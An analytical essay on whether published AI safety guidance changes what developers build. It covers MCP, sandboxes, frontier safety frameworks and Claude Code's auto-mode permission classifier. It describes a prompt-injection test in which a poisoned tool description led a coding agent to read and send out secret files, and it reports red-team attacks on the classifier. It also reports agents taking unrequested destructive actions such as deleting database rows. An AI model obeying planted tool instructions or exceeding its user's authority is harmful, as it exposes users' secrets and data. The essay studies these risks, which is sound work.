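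The foundation has grown quickly since. Agentic AI Foundation (2026) counted 305 member organisations on 22 October 2026, and on the same day Deutscher (2026) reported that it was adding four more open-source AI tools. The foundation's *Projects* lists Agent Skills, the open version of the skills format, and Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google started to let agents from different companies work together.

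MCP has also changed a lot under its new owner. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes the July 2026 version as a break with the earlier standard, especially for companies that run MCP on many servers. Anthropic now has to persuade the project's other maintainers if it wants a stricter safety clause.

MCP might have spread even without a popular product. Claude Code cannot have launched it, because Zhu and colleagues date that agent's debut to February 2025, three months after the protocol's release, though the Claude desktop app did use MCP from the start. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* attributes the protocol's rapid growth to its being open from the beginning. GitHub has some interest in that explanation because its owner, Microsoft, backs the foundation, but rivals would have been unlikely to adopt a protocol that Anthropic could withdraw.

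Other protocols help separate the effect of openness on adoption from that of popularity. A2A was open and backed by Google, yet Staufer and colleagues found it in only six of 30 agents, all business platforms, and Barbaste and colleagues found it in one of eleven. A2A is several months younger than MCP, and developers need it less because few people yet run agents from several companies together. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to code editors, appeared in six of those eleven. It came from Zed, which makes a code editor but does not sell a leading agent.

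These cases suggest that to spread, a protocol must solve an urgent problem, have open terms and be used by at least one working program. Zed's editor could serve as that program just as well as a best-selling agent could. Developers needed a way to connect models to tools, so a shared protocol would probably have appeared without Claude. Anthropic's existing users and reputation more likely affected which company's protocol won, and therefore which company wrote the first version of its security advice.

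### The same protocol with different protections

The people who write a protocol's advice have limited control over what happens in practice. In November 2025, for *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026), Huang, Huang and Milani Fard connected seven programs that use MCP to tools with malicious instructions in their descriptions. One tool was presented as a way to add two numbers, but its description included instructions to first read files containing passwords and keys and pass their contents along in an extra field called "sidenote".

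The code editor Cursor read the files and sent their contents, while its user saw only a request to add two numbers. It also failed the other three attacks. Claude Desktop refused to read the files and fully resisted all but one of the attacks. Of the seven programs, only Cline clearly showed users all the details of a tool call and kept complete logs. All seven use the same protocol, but they did not all adopt its safeguards. The results describe versions that are now a year old, and the researchers judged sandboxing from documentation because they had no time to test it.

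Some of the protection came from the model rather than the harness. Cline and Continue, two agents that Anthropic does not make, also refused to read the secret files, and the researchers attributed this to the Claude model both were running. By selling these companies a model, Anthropic had in effect added a safeguard to their products. Many other agents could gain safeguards this way, because nearly all of the 30 agents in the Index rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. But Claude Code ran the same model and still carried out the poisoned request with only partial protection, and a developer can switch models at any time.

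### Sandbox code that anyone can use

Anthropic has also published the code behind Claude Code's optional sandbox as a separate package, sandbox-runtime, which other developers can add to their own agents. This spares them the work of writing their own sandbox, which is the main obstacle to copying one.

Few of the eleven agents have adopted Anthropic's sandbox package. Claude Code uses it, and Pi's users can install it as an extension. OpenAI and Google wrote their own sandboxes. Databricks also wrote its own for Omnigent, a program that runs several companies' agents under one set of rules, even though it could have built on Anthropic's package. Large companies may prefer to control code this sensitive, and the developers who would save the most effort by using the package may not want a sandbox at all.

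Pi's case suggests that a safeguard can spread without commercial pressure. Pi's developers had rejected a built-in sandbox, and no customer demand for Claude Code's features forced them to support one. They could accept Anthropic's package because it was separate and optional. A research institute could have published the same package, though programmers might have been slower to notice or trust it.

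An older tool, Bubblewrap, has spread further. It is an open-source program that isolates other programs, and it existed years before coding agents did. Anthropic's package relies on it on Linux. Codex and Gemini CLI use it too, and mini-SWE-agent, from Princeton and Stanford, can also use it. Bubblewrap's developers have influenced agent safety in four of the eleven systems without selling an agent, writing principles for one or sitting on a standards committee.

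The developers of the sandboxing tool Bubblewrap could not decide whether an agent would turn it on. Anthropic could decide this for Claude Code, and it left the sandbox off by default in the version that Barbaste and colleagues studied. Competitors could therefore reuse Anthropic's code but had no strict default to match.

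## Does published guidance change what developers build?

The best evidence that published guidance influences developers is the spread of safety frameworks after Anthropic issued its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. For instance, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. The policy grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, defined the lower levels in detail and left those for models several generations away mostly blank. Within eighteen months, eleven other companies had written similar frameworks, though no law required them to.

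### Who followed, and when

| Date | New frameworks | Months after Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | 0 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | 3 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | 8 |
| Summer 2024 | Magic, Naver | About 10 |
| February 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (a draft) | 17 |
| By March 2025 | Nvidia | 18 at most |

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that "within a few months" the other companies "all followed suit", according to CFR's transcript. Steven Adler, who wants minimum safety practices for every frontier developer, points out that Meta took 17 months. Amodei's claim is accurate for OpenAI, somewhat overstated for Google DeepMind and wrong for the rest. Anthropic (2026) has since made a narrower claim about only those two companies. Products also changed a lot in that time. When Anthropic wrote its policy, language models were mostly chat programs,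 and by the month Meta published its framework, Anthropic was releasing Claude Code.

### Why they followed

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities but has none to sell, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, shortly before the first company tried it. Anthropic showed that a company competing at the frontier could adopt such a policy and stay in business.

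Governments also pressed developers to publish safety policies. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish theirs, and several did so that October, before OpenAI released its framework. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and four more signed later. Six companies published theirs that February, most of them in the days before the summit opened.

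After that the list stopped growing. The March and December 2025 editions of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) list the same twelve companies. The cluster at the deadline, followed by nine months with no additions, suggests that the deadline prompted companies to publish. If they had been copying one another to win customers or recruits, they would probably have published at scattered times, and more would have followed. Even so, eight of the twenty signatories missed the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published no framework, including Mistral and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

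Anthropic's market position explains little of this. In September 2023, Claude had been publicly available for only a couple of months, while ChatGPT had tens of millions of users. OpenAI's customers weren't threatening to leave over a missing safety framework. Anthropic's standing as a frontier model developer probably mattered more, because rivals could not easily dismiss its policy as the work of outsiders who had never trained a large model.

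Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and METR's idea probably influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while the Seoul commitments probably led most of the other developers to adopt frameworks. But the two causes are hard to separate, because the Seoul text followed the RSP's structure of risk thresholds and matching safeguards. If Anthropic's policy helped shape what governments asked for, it influenced Meta and Microsoft indirectly. Lawmakers then adopted the same structure. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models have similar requirements.

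### What the copies contained

All twelve companies on METR's December list described safeguards for models in use, and all twelve described some form of accountability. All of them also provided for updating the policy later. Agreement was weaker on provisions that could cost a company a product:

- Nine set conditions for halting deployment.
- Eight set conditions for halting development.
- Seven undertook to test models in a way that would not underestimate their abilities.

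All twelve companies had signed the Seoul commitments, which included a promise not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI nevertheless left conditions for halting development out of the frameworks they published.

The frameworks also concern the model more than the agent built around it. The threats they cover most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and they don't advise developers on when an agent should ask before deleting a file. The AI Agent Index found that half of its 30 products refer to a safety framework, and it found no framework for ten. Only four products had a system card, a published safety report, that covered the agent itself as well as the underlying model. For 25 of the 30, the companies disclosed no internal safety results. Compliance standards such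 as SOC 2, which covers how a company protects its customers' data, were more widespread, and only five products had none on record. Corporate buyers routinely ask suppliers for SOC 2 reports, but few ask for a policy on catastrophic risk.

The clearest effect of the RSP was on Anthropic itself. To meet the policy's requirements for models that might help with chemical or biological weapons, the company developed classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It switched on the full set of safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic credits the policy with making staff treat this work as a condition of launching a model. It also says some other companies have since built similar biology classifiers, which is better evidence of influence than their publishing similarly structured frameworks.

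### The end of the pause commitment

The original policy also contained a much more demanding promise. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes it as requiring Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. On 24 February 2026 the company dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of the RSP. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a safety roadmap, with goals that the company will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments.

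Anthropic gave several reasons:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
- **Little government action.** Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, and American federal policy moved towards competitiveness instead.
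- **Safeguards beyond one company.** The research institute RAND had described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argues that some of the old commitments make sense only if competitors match them, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Otherwise, it could fall behind less careful companies, which it believes would be worse for safety. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic then issued three more versions between April and the end of May.

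Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He conceded that people had easily come to think Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this. He had pushed for the change for about a year because he thought some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work, and he hoped other companies would make similar changes.

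In the discussion that followed *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP was binding. Another argued that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such policies to work through regulation, and that his earlier writing had mentioned "escape clauses" in case a reckless rival was close to building a better model. His reply is a fair defence of his own record but a less convincing defence of the policy, since a reader of the 2023 text would reasonably have taken its commitment to pause as unconditional.

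Another commenter called the revision "the breaking of a meaningful promise" and said many people had relied on it, some when making career decisions. Karnofsky guessed that such complaints were at least partly true, but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. Publishing the pause commitment made its withdrawal visible and somewhat embarrassing but did not prevent it.

The new laws did not preserve the pause either. They require developers to publish a framework and, in California, to follow it, but the developer writes the framework and chooses the conditions. Other companies and lawmakers mainly took from Anthropic's document the duty to explain how a company manages its risks.

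### Advice that engineers used

Engineers can use the five workflow patterns in Anthropic's *Building effective agents* the same day, with no such sacrifice. Developers of Spring AI, a Java framework, soon turned the patterns into working code. Spring AI's documentation credits Anthropic for the pattern descriptions and diagrams and recommends reading the original guide first. LangChain and Vercel, which also make software for building AI applications, draw on the guide in their documentation.

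Spring's developers adopted Anthropic's advice on simplicity and supplied a framework to carry it out, even though Anthropic's engineers had warned that frameworks can hide what the model is doing and make mistakes harder to find.

Spring's documentation left out most of the guide's advice on safety. None of the guide's few safety recommendations, such as testing agents in a sandbox, appears in the documentation's list of best practices, which covers starting simple, handling errors and balancing speed against accuracy. None of the code examples includes a step where a person approves an action. The omission is understandable, because a workflow with fixed steps needs less supervision than an agent does. Still, a programmer who learned the patterns from Spring would have missed the guide's advice on limiting the damage when software fails.

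Finished products also resemble what Anthropic advises. Barbaste and colleagues compared their eleven coding agents with four articles that Anthropic published between December 2024 and September 2025, starting with *Building effective agents*. None of the eleven runs on a general-purpose framework such as LangChain. None searches code by converting it into numerical representations of meaning, a technique Anthropic's engineers treated as secondary to ordinary file search. At least seven split large tasks between a coordinating agent and helpers, as another of the articles describes. Even mini-SWE-agent, which has almost no safety controls, limits steps and cost. A step limit, one of the few precautions in *Building effective agents*, also saves the user money.

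The match does not show that developers followed the advice. Barbaste and colleagues call it suggestive and say it cannot establish a cause. Aider, one of the eleven, is older than the guide. Anthropic's engineers wrote from experience with dozens of teams, so they may have described what good teams were already doing. Teams that try to keep an agent fast, cheap and easy to fix will also tend to reach similar designs, whatever they have read.

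Anthropic's engineers warned that most coding tasks offer less work to do in parallel than research does. Seven of the eleven agents use helpers for coding, but Barbaste and colleagues found that these helpers mostly explore a codebase and seldom write code in parallel, which is compatible with the warning. Developers could have learned the limits of parallel coding from Anthropic or from watching their own agents get in each other's way.

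Spring's credit to Anthropic is therefore the strongest evidence that the guide had an effect, and it shows influence on teaching material and example code. The guide plausibly influenced the leading agents too, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

### Two experiments

Cases like these don't show what developers would have done without the guidance. Researchers have studied that question through controlled experiments in two related subjects, professional ethics and app security.

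McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, studied the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing, with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers who had at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, learned that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others learned that it was based on the ACM code and saw a short version with a link to the full text.

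Everyone then judged the same eleven situations in random order, choosing between two actions or answering that they were unsure. The researchers had adapted most of these from questions programmers had posted online, and others from an earlier study of business ethics. In one, the developer could finish the work by taking company data home on a personal drive or by staying late at the office. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code chose to take the data home, as did six of the 56 who had not.

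The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the eleven decisions, among students or professionals. The researchers recorded the students' visits to the page to check whether they had read it, and removing the two who had barely looked did not change the result. Emerson Murphy-Hill said in a university announcement (NC State, 2018) that the team was "unable to find any effect" on developers' decisions.

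The study measured only what people said they would do. It could also have missed a modest effect. On a question about a duty to report a problem, 71% of professionals who had seen the code chose a particular answer, compared with 59% of those who had not, a gap that chance could explain. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment tested what the text of the code adds to a general appeal. In other fields, several earlier studies found that codes reduced unethical choices, and others found that they made no difference.

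In a more encouraging side result, none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests, said they would write test-evading software. Students who did not mention the scandal were more willing to do so. The researchers had not assigned anyone to learn about the scandal, so students who follow the news may differ in other ways. But a specific story of harm may change behaviour more than a list of principles does, which would favour guidance built on incidents, such as OWASP's.

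In the other experiment, *You Get Where You're Looking for* (2016), Acar, Backes and colleagues asked 54 Android programmers, most of them students, to complete four tasks in an unfinished app, such as storing a user's password and connecting safely to a server. Participants had 20 to 30 minutes for each task. The researchers assigned them in rotation to one of four sources of help: Google's official Android documentation, the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, two books, or anything they liked. The researchers checked beforehand that each source contained a secure solution to every task, and did not mention security in the instructions.

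Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) give the results in an article on the experiment:

| Source of help | Tasks with working code | Working solutions that were secure |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 67% | 18 of 35 (51%) |
| Free choice | Not given | 19 of 29 (66%) |
| Books | 66% | 27 of 37 (73%) |
| Official documentation | 40% | 18 of 21 (86%) |

The documentation group and the Stack Overflow group each produced 18 solutions that worked and were secure. The Stack Overflow group also produced 17 that worked but were insecure, against three from the documentation group. The official documentation therefore does very well in the last column's percentages because it led to fewer insecure solutions, although it did not lead to more secure ones. There were fewer insecure solutions partly because many of its readers never got anything working.

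In a real job those programmers would have kept looking, and the free-choice group shows what would probably have happened next. Everyone in that group opened the official documentation, which made up at least half of the pages each of them visited, not counting Google searches. But as the deadline approached, they often pasted in code from Stack Overflow, and their results for both working and secure code ended up closer to those of the Stack Overflow group. Some did this knowingly, including one participant who said "I know this is a very bad idea" and used the code anyway.

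Readers of the official documentation could often explain the secure approach correctly, and sometimes sketch it, without being able to write the code. On Stack Overflow, by contrast, 20 of the 41 relevant discussions that participants visited contained working code, but in half of those 20 every example was insecure. Acar and colleagues concluded that official documentation needs secure examples that are based on the problems people post and that programmers can copy directly.

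Both experiments predate coding agents. A programmer who once searched Stack Overflow may now ask a model, which could follow the official documentation more closely than a programmer short on time, or could reproduce insecure code from its training data. Even if developers never read published guidance, it may still affect what they build if their agents read it.

### Help with the task, or a cost to accept

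Most of these cases suggest that guidance spreads when it helps developers finish work they already want to do, and fades when it requires them to give something up. Java programmers got working patterns from Anthropic's guide, and Spring's developers turned them into code within weeks. Anthropic could have lost its place at the frontier by keeping its pause commitment, and it withdrew the commitment before it ever had to pause. Most American agencies ignored NIST's advice to use DMARC, an email standard, until a directive made it compulsory, perhaps because much of the benefit of rejecting forged email goes to the people who would have received it.

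That explanation fits the ACM experiment less well. Participants gave up nothing by choosing the ethical answer on a questionnaire, yet the code of ethics still made no difference. A better explanation is that the code gave them little they could use. Of the 105 professionals, 100 already thought ethical behaviour was important to an organisation's success. They lacked answers to particular dilemmas, which a page of principles rarely contains. Guidance can therefore fail because it is too general, even when following it requires no sacrifice.

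The Android experiment shows a similar problem with good advice. The official documentation was correct and was written for exactly these tasks, but it took too long to turn into code, and developers judge help by whether it works in the time they have.

Anthropic's biology classifiers are the best counterexample, because Anthropic built them even though they were expensive to develop and annoyed legitimate customers. Three differences from the pause may explain this. The requirement was specific, Anthropic had tied it to a stage its models were about to reach, and the company could meet it alone "at reasonable costs", in its own words. Companies do sometimes follow expensive guidance, then, but they are more likely to do so when they can afford it even if their rivals do nothing.

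This suggests that anyone who wants agent developers to add an approval step before payments should publish code for it in the frameworks developers already use, and make the step easier to keep than to remove. A sentence in a list of principles would probably achieve much less. If Spring's examples had included such a step, programmers who copied them would have had the safeguard without deciding to add it.

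Neither experiment varied how inconvenient the advice was to follow, so the explanation rests on comparing cases that differ in many other ways. Researchers could test it directly, and fairly simply, by asking programmers to build an agent that spends money. One group would get a written principle about human approval, another would get the same principle with working code, and a third would get code that also makes the agent noticeably slower. The researchers could then count how many of the finished agents ask for approval before paying, and how many still do after the programmers have had a chance to speed them up.

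## Does finding the right rule require running a product?

Developers are more likely to follow specific guidance, but someone first has to work out which rule protects people. The best-documented attempt to do this for agents involves the rule that a coding agent should ask its user before each change. Anthropic published the rule, built it into Claude Code, gathered evidence that it protected users poorly, and replaced it about a year later. Collecting some of that evidence required having a popular agent, but other people could have collected the rest, and several since have.

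### From Manual mode to auto mode

When Anthropic published its framework in August 2025, Claude Code asked for approval before changing code or systems unless the user chose otherwise. This slowed long tasks because programmers could not leave the agent to work unattended. Some turned the prompts off, which Anthropic considered dangerous outside an isolated environment. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an option between approving each change and turning off the prompts, at first as a preview for customers on the Team plan.

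In auto mode, Claude can read and search files without review. It can also edit files in the project folder without review, because a programmer can inspect and undo those edits with version-control software. The classifier reviews most other actions, such as requests to websites and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage review, in which a fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking, and a slower check reconsiders whatever the filter blocked. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. However, the slower check also let through a few dangerous actions that the filter had blocked.

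The classifier reads the user's messages and the proposed actions but not Claude's explanations, so Claude can't sway it with a plausible excuse. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic extended auto mode in steps:

| Date in 2026 | Status of auto mode |
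|---|---|
| 24 March | Available as a preview on the Team plan |
| 14 August | Default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| By 28 September | Default for terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan, including through cloud providers |
| Late October | Planned start of its rollout as the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans |

*Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) already described the September version on the 28th. The current rules are in *Choose a permission mode*, a page in Anthropic's product documentation. People who had chosen a different default can keep it. In the newest versions, unattended automated runs start in Manual mode, and Claude Code blocks any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged approval in advance. Anthropic says auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace human review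 of sensitive operations.

### What the usage records showed

When Anthropic announced the August change, it argued that the old rule had largely stopped working. Users approved 97% of the permission prompts they saw, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Almost half of the people using Claude Code in a terminal had written rules that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

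The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users review carelessly, because a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic accepts that most prompts were probably for safe commands, but notes that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed and only 3% of single actions. This suggests that people push back when they see something they can judge. But a user who rejects a plan may just want a better one, and the button for rejecting it reads "No, keep planning". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

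The sessions that started without prompts are stronger evidence, because they don't require guessing what users were thinking. An approval rule can't protect someone who has switched it off, and for that person auto mode is stricter than what came before. In March, Anthropic had called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who skipped all the prompts but "arguably a regression" for people who checked every action carefully. The records show that many people skipped the prompts, but not how many checked carefully, because careful and careless approvals look the same in a log.

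Outsiders have found signs of the same problem without any logs. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September, about four-fifths of whom used Claude Code. They asked about seven kinds of action, including running destructive commands and reading files that hold secrets, and 64% of developers said they often approved at least one kind without close review. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said this. Developers who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who had not (70% against 43%).

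The survey relies on self-reports, and the researchers did not try to recruit a representative sample. It also can't measure how many dangerous requests people let through. But it does show that inattention is common among developers who are careful in other parts of their work, which approval logs can't show.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) uses a different source, 290 reports about agents' handling of files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompts didn't give enough information to decide. For example, a programmer who sees only the name of a script can't tell what it will do.

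### What 1,053 testers missed

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

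The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed. If both had reviewed every command, together they would have caught 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this kind of decline, and the classifier's results did not change with session length. But fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even near the start. They may not have recognised the danger, or may not have thought it was their job to look for it. If they did not understand the prompts, showing fewer would help only a little. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing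 of the swap was random. If it wasn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the beginning.

The testers were not working on their own code, and a programmer whose own database was at risk would probably have read more closely. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. The 89% also depends on which dangerous commands Anthropic chose, since clearly dangerous ones should be easier for a classifier to catch. In March, Anthropic had tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

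People did much better in a smaller experiment on everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, analysed results from 113 people who did not work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones.

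Several differences could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's participants had only 18 decisions to make, and supervising the assistant was their whole task. The prompts described each action in ordinary language. Some of the unrequested actions were also mild ones that many users would welcome, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly nine in ten participants approved. The result suggests that asking for approval can work better when the agent asks rarely and in plain words. It doesn't justify the old Claude Code rule, since programmers see far more prompts and the commands are harder to read.

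Yan also tested whether people could protect themselves by setting rules in advance. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, 35 participants chose whether the assistant could always do it, had to ask first, or could never do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked permission for an unrequested action, they approved it two-thirds of the time, more often than people who had set no rules. Overall, they blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions.

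### Harm in real sessions

An experiment with testers can't show what happens when people use an agent for their own work. Anthropic therefore looked at Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

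This is the most relevant comparison because it concerns harm rather than attention, but it has serious weaknesses. Flagged sessions are not a random sample. If the safety systems flagged harmless auto mode sessions more readily than harmless manual ones, the extra harmless sessions would lower auto mode's percentage even if auto mode prevented no harm. People also had to choose auto mode in May and June, so its users may have differed from other users in experience or type of work. The grader was also a model from the company whose product was being tested. The gap held at every level of severity that Anthropic examined, which makes a chance result less likely but doesn't remove any of these biases.

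Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, was one of two outside companies that tested auto mode for Anthropic. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones, which Anthropic used to strengthen the classifier. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier to pass. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were harsher than ordinary use, so 7% is not an estimate of what auto mode misses day to day.

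The other company, Trajectory Labs, tried 720 prompt injection attacks on Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks turned off. The models resisted nearly all attacks without the classifier, so the test provides little evidence about how well the classifier works.

### Independent tests and critics

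*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first evaluation independent of Anthropic, reported less favorable results. It was published on 4 April, eleven days after the launch, and used 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the limits of the task were not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond the user's authority. The classifier checked only 160 of the 253 actions. Among those, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

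Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately wrote ambiguous tasks, while Anthropic used cases from ordinary work. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April. The result from Ji and colleagues still matters for choosing a rule, because asking the user is most valuable when a request is ambiguous, such as when only the user knows whether "clean up" includes the old backups.

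Simon Willison, a developer and persistent critic of auto mode, agreed in August that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he pointed out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's own experiment, and he wanted more independent confirmation of its claims about prompt injection. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026), published on 27 August, reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack that, by his account, got past auto mode 80% of the time.

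Willison (2026) prefers isolation to a second model's judgement. At the March launch, he wrote that he wanted coding agents to run by default in a robust sandbox with fixed limits. Neither fatigue nor an attacker's persuasion can weaken those limits. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, similarly treats permission rules and sandboxes as enforced controls, and written instructions to an agent as only advice.

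Anthropic replies that sandboxes take a lot of upkeep because users must configure each new capability, and that any task needing the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Tests by Zhu and colleagues support part of this, since agents became much less useful without free network access. Anthropic's published tests compared auto mode with prompts and with no checks at all, but not with a sandbox that was on by default. They therefore support replacing constant prompts with auto mode, but they don't show that it was the best replacement.

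### What each kind of evidence required

| Question | What it took to answer | Did it need a popular agent? |
|---|---|---|
| How many users switch prompts off? | Usage records | Yes |
| Did serious harm fall in real sessions? | Usage records and a way to grade them | Yes |
| Do people notice a dangerous request? | Paid participants and a test environment | No |
| Do developers say they read requests closely? | A questionnaire | No |
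| How much does auto mode miss? | Access to auto mode and a set of test tasks | Only someone else's |
| Can another approval system do better? | Test tasks and an agent that researchers can modify | No |

The experiment that did most to discredit the old rule required money, a vendor and a coding agent for the testers to use. A research institute could have run it in August 2025, when Anthropic published its framework. Yan had no institutional funding and paid participants $10 each, roughly $1,200 in total. The idea behind such experiments was also old. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people paid less attention to security warnings the more often they saw them.

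Besides testing, outsiders have also built alternatives. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Caper because it isn't always clear from a command's text what the command will do. Caper runs each command in an isolated container with the network switched off and records its effects. A model compares those effects with the user's request, and Caper undoes the command if the model rejects it. On 682 tasks in which a careless agent could cause harm, the harm occurred in 19.7% of cases with no approval system, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper.

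This tests two designs more than it tests Anthropic's product, because the researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier and a Chinese model as its agent. Caper also can't undo anything that leaves the container, such as a message sent to a customer. But its developers tested it inside Claude Code too, using Claude Code's hooks to replace the built-in classifier, and it reduced harm from 14.8% to 10.0%.

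Outside researchers depend on what the vendor makes available. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, could measure auto mode only inside Claude Code, because Anthropic has not released auto mode's source code or offered it separately. The paper's results for auto mode also cover fewer actions than those for other defences, because Claude never proposed some of the actions the researchers wanted to test.

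They also lack records of real decisions. *Hedwig* (2026) describes an approval system that learns from a user's past answers when to ask again, which might reduce prompts without giving every user the same rule. Its developers tested it on two simulated users, one cautious and one permissive, with 20 decisions each. Such a test can show that the system adapts, but not whether real people's answers are consistent enough to learn from. They may not be, since Yan's participants asked for a say in almost everything and then approved most of what they saw. A company with millions of users could check this in its records.

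### Correction or retreat?

On one reading, Anthropic's experience led it to correct a rule that sounded safe but did not protect people. A quarter of sessions had no prompts, and testers who did see prompts let most dangerous commands through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget. A system that asks for approval of 500 actions a day may therefore protect its user less than one that asks for approval of five, because the routine requests use up the attention needed for the dangerous one. If that is right, the August 2025 sentence described a safeguard that did little in practice, and better wording would not have fixed it.

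On the other reading, running a commercial product led Anthropic to loosen a published norm. Interruptions annoy customers, and Anthropic reports that teams using auto mode get more work done, so it had a business reason to remove interruptions whatever the safety data showed. In March it considered auto mode arguably worse than careful review, and five months later it made auto mode the default for careful users too. The classifier had improved by then, but the participants in Anthropic's experiment were not careful users.

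Two details fit the commercial reading better. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Fatigue with approval prompts can't explain that, because asking what the user meant is different from asking permission to run a command. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and Anthropic had written in April about training Claude to do so.

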